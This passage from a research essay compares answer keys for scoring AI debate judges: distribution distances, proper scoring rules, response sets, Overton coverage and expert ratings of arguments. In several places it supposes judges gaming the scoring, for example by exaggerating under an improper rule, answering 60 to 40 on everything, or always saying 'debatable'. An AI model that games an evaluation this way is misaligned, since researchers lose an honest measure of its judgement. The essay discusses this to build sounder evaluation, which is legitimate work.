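The average of 60 to 40 and 90 to 10 is 75 to 25, and the resulting divergence is 0.09. Some papers, including the source of the ChaosNLI figures above, report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.30 here. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives the divergence's maximum as 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural ones. Readers therefore can't compare figures from different papers without checking whether each reports the divergence or the distance, and which logarithm it uses.

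| Verdict (adopt to reject) | Total variation | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| "Adopt" only | 0.40 | 0.32 | infinite | 0.24 |
| "Reject" only | 0.60 | 0.72 | infinite | 0.40 |

These measures all ignore any order among the answers. Suppose the options were to adopt the policy, run a pilot or reject it, and the panel still split six to four between adopting and rejecting. One judge puts all the weight on "adopt". Another puts 60% on "adopt" and 40% on "pilot". Both have a total variation distance of 0.4, although the second judge came closer to the four experts who wanted to reject. **Wasserstein distance** multiplies the weight that has to move by the number of steps it moves. The first judge's 40% must move two steps,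 from "adopt" to "reject", so the distance is 0.8. The second judge's 40% must move only one step, from "pilot" to "reject", so the distance is 0.4. With two answers, Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

Whichever measure they use, researchers need to know what score is realistic. One way to find out is to compare human annotators with each other. For speeches about migration in the German parliament, *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found an average total variation distance of 0.49 between a group of models and the human annotators. That is close to the distance of 0.45 between two groups of the human annotators, and random labelling scored 0.75.

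### Why the verdict has to be graded

Suppose a judge must name one answer, and the researcher scores it by drawing one of the ten experts at random and checking whether they agree. If the judge says "adopt" with probability $r$, the chance of agreement is

$$0.6r + 0.4(1 - r) = 0.4 + 0.2r$$

This is highest when $r = 1$. A judge who always says "adopt" agrees with the expert 60% of the time. One who imitates the panel, saying "adopt" 60% of the time and "reject" 40%, agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With more than two answers, picking in proportion still never beats always picking the most popular one.

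Comparing the judge's single pick with the whole distribution also favors the majority answer, since the total variation distance is 0.4 for "adopt" and 0.6 for "reject". The spread affects only how much worse the minority answer scores. Its distance is 0.2 greater than the majority answer's when the panel split six to four and 0.8 greater when it split nine to one, but in both cases the judge scores best by naming the majority answer.

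Now let the judge give a graded verdict with weight $q$ on "adopt", and let the penalty be minus the logarithm of the weight on the answer that the randomly drawn expert gave. The expected penalty is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1 - q)$$

Suppose 60% of the experts favor a verdict and the judge gives it probability $q$. The judge's average log penalty against a randomly chosen expert is the cross-entropy from earlier, $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$. Its slope is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero when $q = 0.6$, so the judge does best by matching the panel distribution.

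A scoring rule is proper if reporting the honest proportions gives the best expected score. Squared error is one such rule. If 60% of a panel favors "adopt" and the verdict is scored against a randomly chosen expert, the expected penalty is 0.48 for a 60 to 40 verdict, 0.66 for 90 to 10 and 0.80 for "adopt" alone.

Manhattan distance is not proper in this sense. If experts split 60 to 40 in favor of "adopt", a verdict of 60 to 40 has an expected distance of 0.96 from a random expert's answer, while a verdict of "adopt" alone has 0.80, so the judge scores better by exaggerating. Comparing the verdict with the whole panel's shares removes this problem, since only an exact match then scores zero. The problem can partly return with only two or three experts, because their shares are a rough sample of opinion in the field and a judge can do better by predicting a lopsided split.

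The spread therefore affects how a judge should answer only if its verdict can express degrees of support, or if researchers pool verdicts from several runs before scoring them. Suppose an AI judge gives ten "adopt" or "reject" verdicts on the same transcript. If researchers score each verdict separately and average the scores, the best result is ten for "adopt". If they first pool the verdicts into shares, the best result is six for "adopt" and four for "reject", which matches the panel's split.

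### A competition to predict disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict how people had disagreed about short texts. The organisers scored the teams on two tasks. In the soft-label task, teams predicted the share of annotators who gave each label. In the perspectivist task, they predicted each annotator's label.

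Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy. The organisers dropped it because one of them, Giulia Rizzi, had shown with co-authors in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. They replaced it with Manhattan distance for datasets with unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for those with rating scales.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Best soft-label score | Score for always predicting the commonest distribution |
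|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a social media reply is ironic | 18,778 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Par | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a text | 500 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

On irony, the best system's predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for the simple baseline. The gain was much larger on Par and VariErr NLI, where the same four annotators labelled every item and explained their choices in writing.

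The Opt-ICL system came first overall in both tasks. It gave a language model an annotator's past labels, had it predict how that person would label a new text, and added up the predictions to get the share of annotators choosing each label. All three leading teams predicted individual annotators' labels and derived the distribution from them. Past labels helped Opt-ICL a great deal, but demographic details hardly helped, though another team benefited from information about annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

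Individual annotators' labels were hard to predict when there were many annotators. MultiPICo had 506, and Opt-ICL got 28.9% of their labels wrong. Giving everyone the most frequent label got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that. This is the 60% against 52% result in practice. Without good information about a particular person, the best single guess is the most common answer.

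Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A debate experiment with a newly recruited panel would have no record of each expert's past answers, so these results provide little evidence of how well an AI judge could predict the panel's answers.

In an experiment outside the competition, which of two models scored better depended on the answer key. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on majority labels and another on the spread of labels. On a dataset of ironic posts, the first copy matched the majority 79% of the time and the second 74%. The second was much closer to the annotators' distribution, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.13 against 0.66. Some researchers now report both scores, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does.

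### Annotators who disagree with the rest

One reason to keep the whole distribution is that it preserves minority opinions, which models may have trouble predicting. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets of text ratings. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people had rated the same texts differently and compared this with the algorithms' error for that annotator.

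The algorithms did worse on annotators who disagreed more with the others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the maximum possible. On a 100-point scale, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25. How much data an annotator had contributed made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers.

They did not use large language models as predictors because of the cost and because early trials showed no improvement. The result is only a correlation. Someone who often disagrees with others may hold an unusual but consistent view, or may be careless and therefore hard to predict. If the disagreement reflects a consistent view, an AI judge that estimates the panel's split by imagining how each expert would answer could give too little weight to the minority.

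### When the panel's spread contains mistakes

The main objection to scoring against the panel distribution is that it rewards a judge for copying the experts' errors. On a factual question, a well-informed judge could put 86% on "adopt" after a 7 to 4 vote, as in the earlier calculation, and would lose points for not matching the panel's 64%. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest reporting of what the panel said even when the judge has good reason to think the panel is wrong.

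Random slips cause a different problem because they make experts look more divided than they are. If nine in ten experts favour adopting a policy but each gives the wrong answer by accident one time in ten, the expected split is 82 to 18. Real annotators may be less reliable than that. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. Specialists answering a question about their own field would presumably be more consistent, but a researcher would have to check by asking some of them the same question twice.

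Defenders can reply that the majority answer also contains mistakes, and that researchers can try to remove errors before calculating the shares. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do this, and Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem for perspectivism.

A more modest reply is to use the panel distribution only where variation is plausible. If the researcher divides the policy question into forecasts and values, as suggested earlier, only the answers about values would be scored against the distribution. That seems right, because the case for the distribution depends on several answers being defensible, whereas a forecast will eventually turn out true or false.

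### Which experts hold which answer, and why

The distribution does not record who gave each answer or why. A 6 to 4 split over a policy could mean that six economists disagreed with four ethicists, or that both groups were divided. The four experts in the minority might reject the policy because they expect it to fail, or because they think its aim is wrong.

A judge can also match the spread without understanding either side. An AI judge might remember from its training data how economists usually divide on a policy and ignore the debate. A cautious judge could answer 60 to 40 on everything and do fairly well on contested questions. Researchers can detect some of this by including questions with very different splits and by recording the judge's verdict before and after the debate.

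Scoring each expert separately, as the perspectivist task in LeWiDi-2025 did, is more thorough. The judge predicts how each of the ten experts answered, and the score is the share of wrong predictions. This can expose failures that are missed when only the distribution is scored. Suppose six experts chose "adopt" and four chose "reject". If the judge predicts "adopt" for all four who chose "reject", and "reject" for four of the six who chose "adopt", the predicted split is still six to four. The distance from the panel distribution is therefore zero, even though eight of the ten predictions are wrong.

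The method needs information about each expert, such as their answers to earlier questions or a statement of their priorities. Without it, the judge's best strategy is to predict "adopt" for all ten experts and be right about six. The method also makes the verdict about the experts. A judge who predicts all ten correctly has shown an understanding of them, which is useful if the debate is meant to show why informed people differ, but the judge may still have no view about which side argued better.

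### Whose opinions, and in what proportions

Sorensen and colleagues point out that distributional pluralism needs a population to match, and that it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. Even with an expert panel, someone has to choose the experts. If the researcher replaces two supporters of the policy with two opponents, the key changes from 60% "adopt" to 40%, and so does the ideal verdict.

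Sorensen and colleagues mostly have in mind uses in which a model stands in for a population, such as testing a survey before sending it to real people. A judge that helps someone make a decision has a different job. Given the same evidence, an AI adviser that answered in the panel's proportions would tell four governments in ten to reject the policy and the rest to adopt it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs to be tightly controlled. A graded verdict avoids it, because the judge can report the 60 to 40 split and leave the choice to the government.

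Matching proportions also means giving every opinion on the panel its share of the verdict, however bad. If one expert in ten gives an answer that the other nine consider indefensible, the best-scoring verdict still puts 10% on it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. The researcher then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and can't do so from the shares alone, since a sound minority view and a foolish one can each have one supporter in ten.

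## The case for accepting any answer that experts find reasonable

When one expert in ten supports an answer, researchers can ask the other nine what they think of it. The answer is a respectable minority view if most of them would choose differently but could see a competent colleague defending it, and it is probably a mistake if most of them call it one.

The third answer key, the response set, uses each answer's endorsement rate, which is the share of experts who consider it reasonable. A verdict passes if it names an answer whose endorsement rate reaches a chosen threshold, such as half the panel.

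Accepting any answer that experts find reasonable means marking a verdict wrong only when too few experts would defend it. Scoring against the panel majority or the full distribution of opinion also penalizes a judge for picking the less popular of two defensible answers.

### The same vote from two different panels

Suppose two panels of ten experts each vote six to four for "adopt". On one, the tolerant panel, every expert thinks both answers are reasonable and votes on a slight preference. On the other, the divided panel, no expert accepts the other side's answer.

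| | Tolerant panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "adopt" and "reject" | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Experts who find "adopt" reasonable | 10 | 6 |
| Experts who find "reject" reasonable | 10 | 4 |
| Answers that pass at a threshold of one third | both | both |
| Answers that pass at a threshold of one half | both | "adopt" |
| Answers that pass at a threshold of 70% | both | neither |

Both panels have the same majority and the same distribution of opinion, so a verdict scores the same on either panel under both of those keys. The table also shows a limit of the response-set approach. On the divided panel, a threshold of one half gives the same key as a majority vote, although four experts think "reject" is the only reasonable answer. The approach differs most from a majority vote when experts accept answers they would not choose themselves.

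### Forced choices and response sets

The fullest treatment of response sets is *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025). An earlier draft, titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, had somewhat different results. The paper is about "LLM-as-a-judge" systems, which are language models that rate other models' outputs for properties such as toxicity or relevance, rather than about debate. Developers usually check such a judge by asking people to pick one rating for each item and counting how often the judge agrees with the most common pick. Guerdan and colleagues compare this method, which they call forced choice, with asking people for every rating that could reasonably apply.

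An item can have more than one correct rating for several reasons. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity, where an item gives too little information to settle on one interpretation, from vagueness, where nobody has said where the cutoff is. For example, "Should the government adopt this policy?" is ambiguous if the question doesn't say who will pay for it, and vague if it doesn't say how much benefit would justify adoption. The 2025 paper adds disagreement on principle, which can remain even when everyone understands the question the same way.

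Guerdan and colleagues describe how a rater gets from an opinion to a vote in three stages:

1. The stable response set contains the answers that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully.
2. The observed response set contains the answers that the rater actually ticks. It differs from the stable set when the rater overlooks an answer or ticks one by mistake.
3. The forced choice is the single answer that the rater gives when the form allows only one.

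Suppose that 40 of 100 experts accept only "adopt", 20 accept only "reject" and 40 accept both, and that nobody makes mistakes. If the 40 who accept both choose by tossing a coin, the vote will be about 60 to 40 for "adopt". If they all lean towards action, it will be 80 to 20. If they all prefer the status quo, it will be 40 to 60, a majority for "reject", even though every expert still accepts the same answers as before. Guerdan and colleagues call these distortions forced-choice selection effects.

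Now add mistakes. Say each expert has a one in ten chance of ticking the wrong set, and the two wrong sets are equally likely. The observed sets become 39% "adopt" only, 22% "reject" only and 39% both. With coin-tossing, the vote is 58.5% to 41.5%. In matrix form, the calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.585\\0.415\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.9&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.2\\0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

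or, in the paper's notation, $O = F E \theta^*$. Here $\theta^*$ gives the shares of experts with each stable response set, $E$ the chances of each kind of mistake, and $F$ the way experts choose when they accept more than one answer. The vote $O$ mixes all three, but only $\theta^*$ records what the experts think.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover $\theta^*$ from the vote alone, even when raters make no mistakes, if some raters could accept more than one answer and the form doesn't let them say so. A 60 to 40 vote could come from the 40, 20 and 40 split above, from 60 experts who accept only "adopt" and 40 who accept only "reject", or from 100 who accept both and mildly prefer one. Recruiting more experts would measure the vote more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish these three possibilities.

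As a remedy, they propose either asking raters for response sets or adding an option such as "both are reasonable" and telling raters to use it whenever it applies. They call a question with such an option fully specified.

The model assumes that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate and breaks ties in the same way, which is a large simplification for an expert panel. A cautious regulator and a keen reformer may each accept both answers but always favor different ones.

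### How the key can change which judge looks better

An example adapted from Guerdan and colleagues shows why the lost information matters. Of ten experts, five accept only "adopt", four accept only "reject", and one accepts both and votes "adopt", so the vote is six to four for "adopt". Two AI judges then each read the same debate ten times, reporting a response set and a single pick each time.

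- Judge Y accepts only "adopt" in six runs and both answers in the other four, where it picks "reject". Its picks split six to four.
- Judge Z accepts only "adopt" in five runs, only "reject" in four and both in one, where it picks "reject". Its picks split five to five.

Judge Y matches the panel's distribution of picks perfectly, but it finds "adopt" reasonable in all ten runs and "reject" in four, while 60% of the experts accept "adopt" and 50% accept "reject". Judge Z's endorsement rates match the panel's, and it scores worse on the distribution only because it breaks its one tie the other way. A researcher would therefore keep Judge Y if they scored the picks, but Judge Z if they scored the response sets.

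### What the experiments found

The published experiments used nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks. These included rating the toxicity of online comments, rating the quality of summaries and chat replies, and judging natural language inference items that each had 100 human labels. The models answered under both sets of instructions, picking one option under one set and all options that could reasonably apply under the other.

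Guerdan and colleagues then chose judges in different ways and compared how well those judges did their intended tasks, such as deciding which comments to block. In the worst case, the judge chosen by agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In a ranking they published with their code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came only fourth under the standard method.

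They trace the problem to how judges break ties, which varies between models and between models and people. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, all the measures of agreement did about equally well if judges and people leaned the same way when they accepted several answers. When they leaned in opposite directions, choosing a judge by its agreement with the most common pick often led to a poor choice. Careless human ratings did less damage to the rankings, because a mistake in the human data affects every judge's score. However, the simulated mistakes were unrelated to the differences between judges, and the ranking could still change if people's mistakes resembled one judge's habits.

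Guerdan and colleagues had to estimate the human response sets in the experiments because existing datasets contain mostly forced choices. To do so, they assumed how often someone who picked one option would also have accepted another. For toxicity, they assumed a probability, $\beta$, that a person who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

The earlier draft, which tested five judges on one toxicity dataset, gives results for several values of $\beta$. When it was 0.2 or lower, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people most often about which comments to block. At 0.3 or higher, Mistral Small did, and it led by 84% to 55% when $\beta$ was 0.3. Agreement with the most common pick chose Sonnet throughout. The squared-error measure on response sets, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend, also went badly wrong in places. With $\beta$ at zero, it selected Mistral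 Small, which made the same blocking decision as people on 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Sonnet. (That draft's abstract put the largest shortfall from standard methods at 34%. The figure of 31% comes from the published paper and its wider set of tasks.)

The comparison is also somewhat circular. Judges were scored on whether they blocked comments for which enough people would count "toxic" as a reasonable answer. This is itself a response-set standard, so choosing judges by response sets was likely to help. The standard makes sense for a website, which may well want to remove anything that many readers could reasonably find toxic. But a government using a debate to choose a policy probably wants the better policy, and a verdict that half the panel could defend might still favor the worse one.

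So the experiments are good evidence that forced choices can hide what raters think and lead developers to choose the wrong judge. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, and they don't show what would happen with real experts and debate verdicts.

### Naming one reasonable answer or presenting them all

The response-set key lets a judge name one reasonable answer and ignore the rest. Overton pluralism is more demanding because it requires a model's response to present all the reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public discussion. Unlike distributional pluralism, it doesn't require the answers to appear in any particular proportions.

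*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a test of Overton pluralism needs two measures. Coverage is the share of the reasonable answers that the response includes, and validity is the share of the included answers that are reasonable:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|}\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

$M$ is the set of answers in the model's response, and $H$ is the set of answers that people support or consider defensible. Suppose a panel can adopt, pilot or reject a policy, and finds only "adopt" and "reject" reasonable because a pilot would cost nearly as much as the full policy.

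| Answers the judge calls reasonable | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| "Adopt" | 50% | 100% |
| "Adopt" and "reject" | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 67% |
| "Pilot" | 0% | 0% |

A verdict that picks a single answer passes the response-set key if experts find that answer reasonable (100% validity), even if it omits other reasonable answers and so has incomplete coverage. If coverage were the only measure, a judge could get a perfect score by listing every possible answer.

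The last row of the table shows why it can be a mistake to treat a compromise as a fair summary of both sides. There is some evidence that the two differ in practice. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality (a moderate negative correlation).

A judge can present both sides and still pick one. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical cases in which clinical values conflicted and asked for an explanation and a recommendation. The models usually discussed values on both sides before choosing, with an average coverage of 0.86 out of 1, though even a brief mention of a value counted. A debate experiment could copy this format, scoring the judge's explanation for coverage and its pick against the panel's response set.

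This approach would need a careful way to decide whether a view has been covered. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes Overton-Bench, which bases its coverage scores on human judgements. In the benchmark that *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses, people with similar opinions on a question form a group, and a response covers the group if its average rating reaches a threshold. The original instructions ask whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view. An even-handed account of two opposed positions could fail that test with both groups, so the paper also tried asking whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's.

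A simpler option is to let the judge answer "debatable". This gives the judge the same freedom that a fully specified question gives a rater, and nobody has to guess what the judge meant by picking a single answer. The instructions should define the word, because a judge could also declare a tie when the debaters argued equally well or when it couldn't follow the arguments. AI judges also differ in how readily they declare ties. "Debatable" should count as correct only if at least two answers reach the threshold. Otherwise, a judge could avoid every mistake by always answering "debatable".

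### What counts as reasonable

One expert may call any view that a respected colleague has published reasonable, while another may accept only their own. An endorsement rate therefore depends partly on how generous the panel is, and politeness towards colleagues could raise it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes the related point that a reference set depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and what happened when those people disagreed.

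Researchers can narrow the differences by giving every expert the same test. They might ask whether a competent colleague with the same evidence could choose this answer without making a mistake the expert could name. Experts who exclude an answer could then name the mistake, which would make it harder to reject a view just because it is unfamiliar. Including some clearly indefensible answers would show which experts accept every answer. Where a panel combines professions, researchers can also report a separate response set for each. If economists accept both answers and ethicists accept only one, a single endorsement rate would hide that difference.

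Even when carefully defined, the response-set key doesn't suit every question. Before an election, it may be reasonable to forecast a win for either candidate, but one of those forecasts will be wrong. On a factual question, the key accepts false answers if enough experts find them plausible, and a judge gets no credit for working out which answer is true. For such questions, a better key is the panel majority or an estimate of the probability that each answer is correct.

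### The extra work for experts

Asking experts for response sets gives them more work, particularly when a question has many possible answers and they have to consider each one separately. Guerdan and colleagues suggest, but haven't measured, that response sets may be easier than forced choice when there are only two or three options, because people don't have to choose between two acceptable answers. For an AI judge, a response set takes the same number of model calls as a single pick, and the number doubles only if researchers ask for both.

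A researcher who already has forced choices can sometimes avoid repeating the whole survey. Guerdan and colleagues say that about 100 paired ratings, each with both a pick and a response set, are enough to estimate the remaining response sets reasonably well. Failing that, they suggest checking whether the ranking of judges changes under a range of assumptions, or scoring against the distribution with Jensen–Shannon divergence.

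The shortcut is risky for debate questions. It estimates how often people who pick one answer also accept another, then applies that rate to other questions. Someone who votes against a tax cut may accept the opposing view far more readily than someone who votes against assisted dying, so a rate learned from one question could be badly wrong for the other. With only ten experts and a few dozen questions, asking everyone for a response set is probably worth the time.

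### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold can make the scores useless for comparing judges. Suppose researchers ask 100 questions with two possible answers, and both answers pass on 50 of them. A judge who gets 80% of the other 50 right will score 90%, one who gets 60% right will score 80%, and a coin toss will score about 75%. If the threshold is so lenient that both answers pass on 90 questions, the three scores become 98%, 96% and about 95%.

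Guerdan and colleagues address a similar worry in their documentation, that raters will always select several options, by arguing that forced choices only hide the uncertainty. That is a fair reply, but a researcher still needs to distinguish a good judge from one who guesses at random. Reporting a separate score for the questions on which only one answer passed helps. The researcher can also ask the judge which answers are reasonable and measure coverage and validity, so that a judge who always accepts both answers loses points whenever the panel accepts only one.

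A very high threshold creates the opposite problem because it can exclude every answer, as it does for the divided panel at 70%. Researchers then have to drop the question or lower the threshold.

Between these extremes, the right threshold depends on which error does more harm. Guerdan and colleagues treat it as a policy decision, and note that the creators of the toxicity dataset used one half. If the aim is to catch debates that end in advice few experts would defend, a quarter or a third seems low enough to protect serious minority views but high enough to exclude an answer supported by only one eccentric expert on a panel of ten. A hospital that planned to act on the verdict without further review might want 80%.

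Using the endorsement rate itself as the score avoids a cutoff. In the earlier example with 100 experts, 80% accept "adopt" and 60% accept "reject", so the two verdicts would earn 0.8 and 0.6. Small changes in the panel then cause only small changes in the score. But the judge again does best by naming the most widely accepted answer, and loses points for choosing another that most experts also accept.

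Researchers who keep a cutoff should fix it before they see any verdicts, since they could otherwise pick the one that favours their preferred debate format. They should also report results at a few other cutoffs. On a panel of ten, one expert's answer moves an endorsement rate by ten percentage points, and if that changes which judge comes first, the experiment hasn't shown that either judge is better.

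## The case for scoring arguments instead of conclusions

Scoring by the panel majority, the panel distribution or the response set compares a judge's verdict with the experts' opinions about the answer. Some researchers would avoid that comparison because they think experts agree more about the quality of an argument than about which side is right. Two economists who disagree about a policy may still agree that one objection to it is serious and that another rests on a misreading. A researcher could have the judge rate the debaters' arguments, then compare its ratings with the experts' ratings of the same arguments.

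*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) takes this approach to what it calls conceptual questions. Nobody can realistically check the answers to these questions or settle them by an accepted method, but people can make progress on them by considering arguments. Most philosophical questions are of this kind.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is true. But they can probably agree that its trouble with infinite amounts of good is a sensible objection to the general theory and nearly irrelevant to a version limited to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues add that few large philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

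### How experts rated the arguments

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- Centrality: how much it would damage the position if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of the critique is true.
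- Clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue: whether it keeps to one point.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength. A critique of an argument for dualism scores zero for strength if its only objection is that most philosophers reject dualism. Raters therefore can't treat a panel majority as an argument.

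One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to two of the critiques, this fails because a premise already contains an "ought". In the first critique, that premise is the one about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports someone's opinion. In the second, it is the premise that all her beliefs are true, because this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave the second critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques reach the same conclusion, so a key based on conclusions would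 have given them the same score.

### Scoring a judge's ratings

Cooper and colleagues score models in two ways. One, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares critiques of the same position. A model loses nothing if it puts two critiques in the same order as the expert. If it reverses them, it loses the difference between the expert's overall scores, and if it rates them equally, it loses half of that. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a model that preferred the bad one would lose a full point. A model that reversed two critiques she had scored 0.45 and 0.43 would lose only 0.02.

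The custom weighted loss uses all seven scores. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the model's score and the expert's, it is

$$0.5|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't say whether a critique refutes a minor claim or fails to refute a major one. If the expert scores a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight.

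Claude Opus 4 badly misjudged the first Aunt Dahlia critique, giving it 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, where Cooper had given zero for all three. Their other scores matched, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

In the September 2025 ranking, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The differences among these three were not statistically significant. Random ratings scored 0.173, and a few small models did no better. Letting models reason for longer before answering made little difference.

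Newer models do better. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They expect that in about a year, models will start reaching the limit of what this version can measure.

### How far the experts agreed

On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's scores had an average custom loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. In a closer check, four experts rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They first worked alone, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not simply because others disagreed.

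| Ratings compared with the experts' final average | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|
| Each expert before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Each expert after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The first ratings predicted the final ratings fairly well, especially their order. Their ranking error against the final average was between 0.007 and 0.024. GPT-5's ranking error was 0.068, though its margin of error was 0.07.

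Some of the early disagreement came from slips. The loss of Cooper's ratings against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when she rechecked most of them, before seeing anyone else's. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the final average includes each expert's own rating.

Many of the large disagreements arose because the experts read a text differently, and discussion reduced nearly all of these to 0.3 or less. The raters also largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The theory predicts this, but it is only one critique. Cooper and colleagues give no figure for how much the raters agreed about the positions themselves, so their results show that experts can agree about arguments, but not that they agree more about arguments than about conclusions.

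Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One concerned a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its four overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far someone who held the position would already have taken this right into account. It is also hard to judge how damaging the objection is without deciding how much the right matters compared with equality, which is most of the policy question. Experts may therefore agree least about arguments in the debates where a panel is most needed.

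There were also only six raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper. Experts agreed less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), where they rated AI responses about mental health. Even after a 90-minute training session, their agreement was too low for consequential assessments. The researchers warn that longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. The comparison is loose because these experts rated advice rather than arguments.

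### Choosing between one expert and several

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the published ranking uses only her scores to compare the models. The risk of relying on one rater is clear from another unresolved disagreement, about whether poverty makes people less free. The position is that poverty only limits what people can do with their freedom, because freedom is lost only when someone else interferes. The critique's argument is that a person born without legs and a person whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk.

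Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and the other three experts gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A model that answered 0.70 would match two experts exactly but be 0.35 away from the answer key, which is Cooper's rating. A researcher could instead use the average of all four ratings, 0.63, score the model against the whole spread, or accept any score that several experts would defend. So researchers who score arguments still have to choose an answer key, because experts can disagree about arguments too.

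According to Epoch AI, the index for the larger dataset scores a model by correlating its overall ratings with the mean of the experts' overall ratings and multiplying by 100. But the 1,461 arguments have only 2,140 expert ratings, so at least 782 arguments have a single rating. For these, the mean is one person's opinion, usually Cooper's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the same dataset, also compares models with one reference rater.

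### Measuring persuasion with win rates

Researchers without expert ratings can use win rates instead, as Carro and colleagues did in 2025 with 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One asks whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers first identified which answer each of four models favoured and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against the answers they favoured, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

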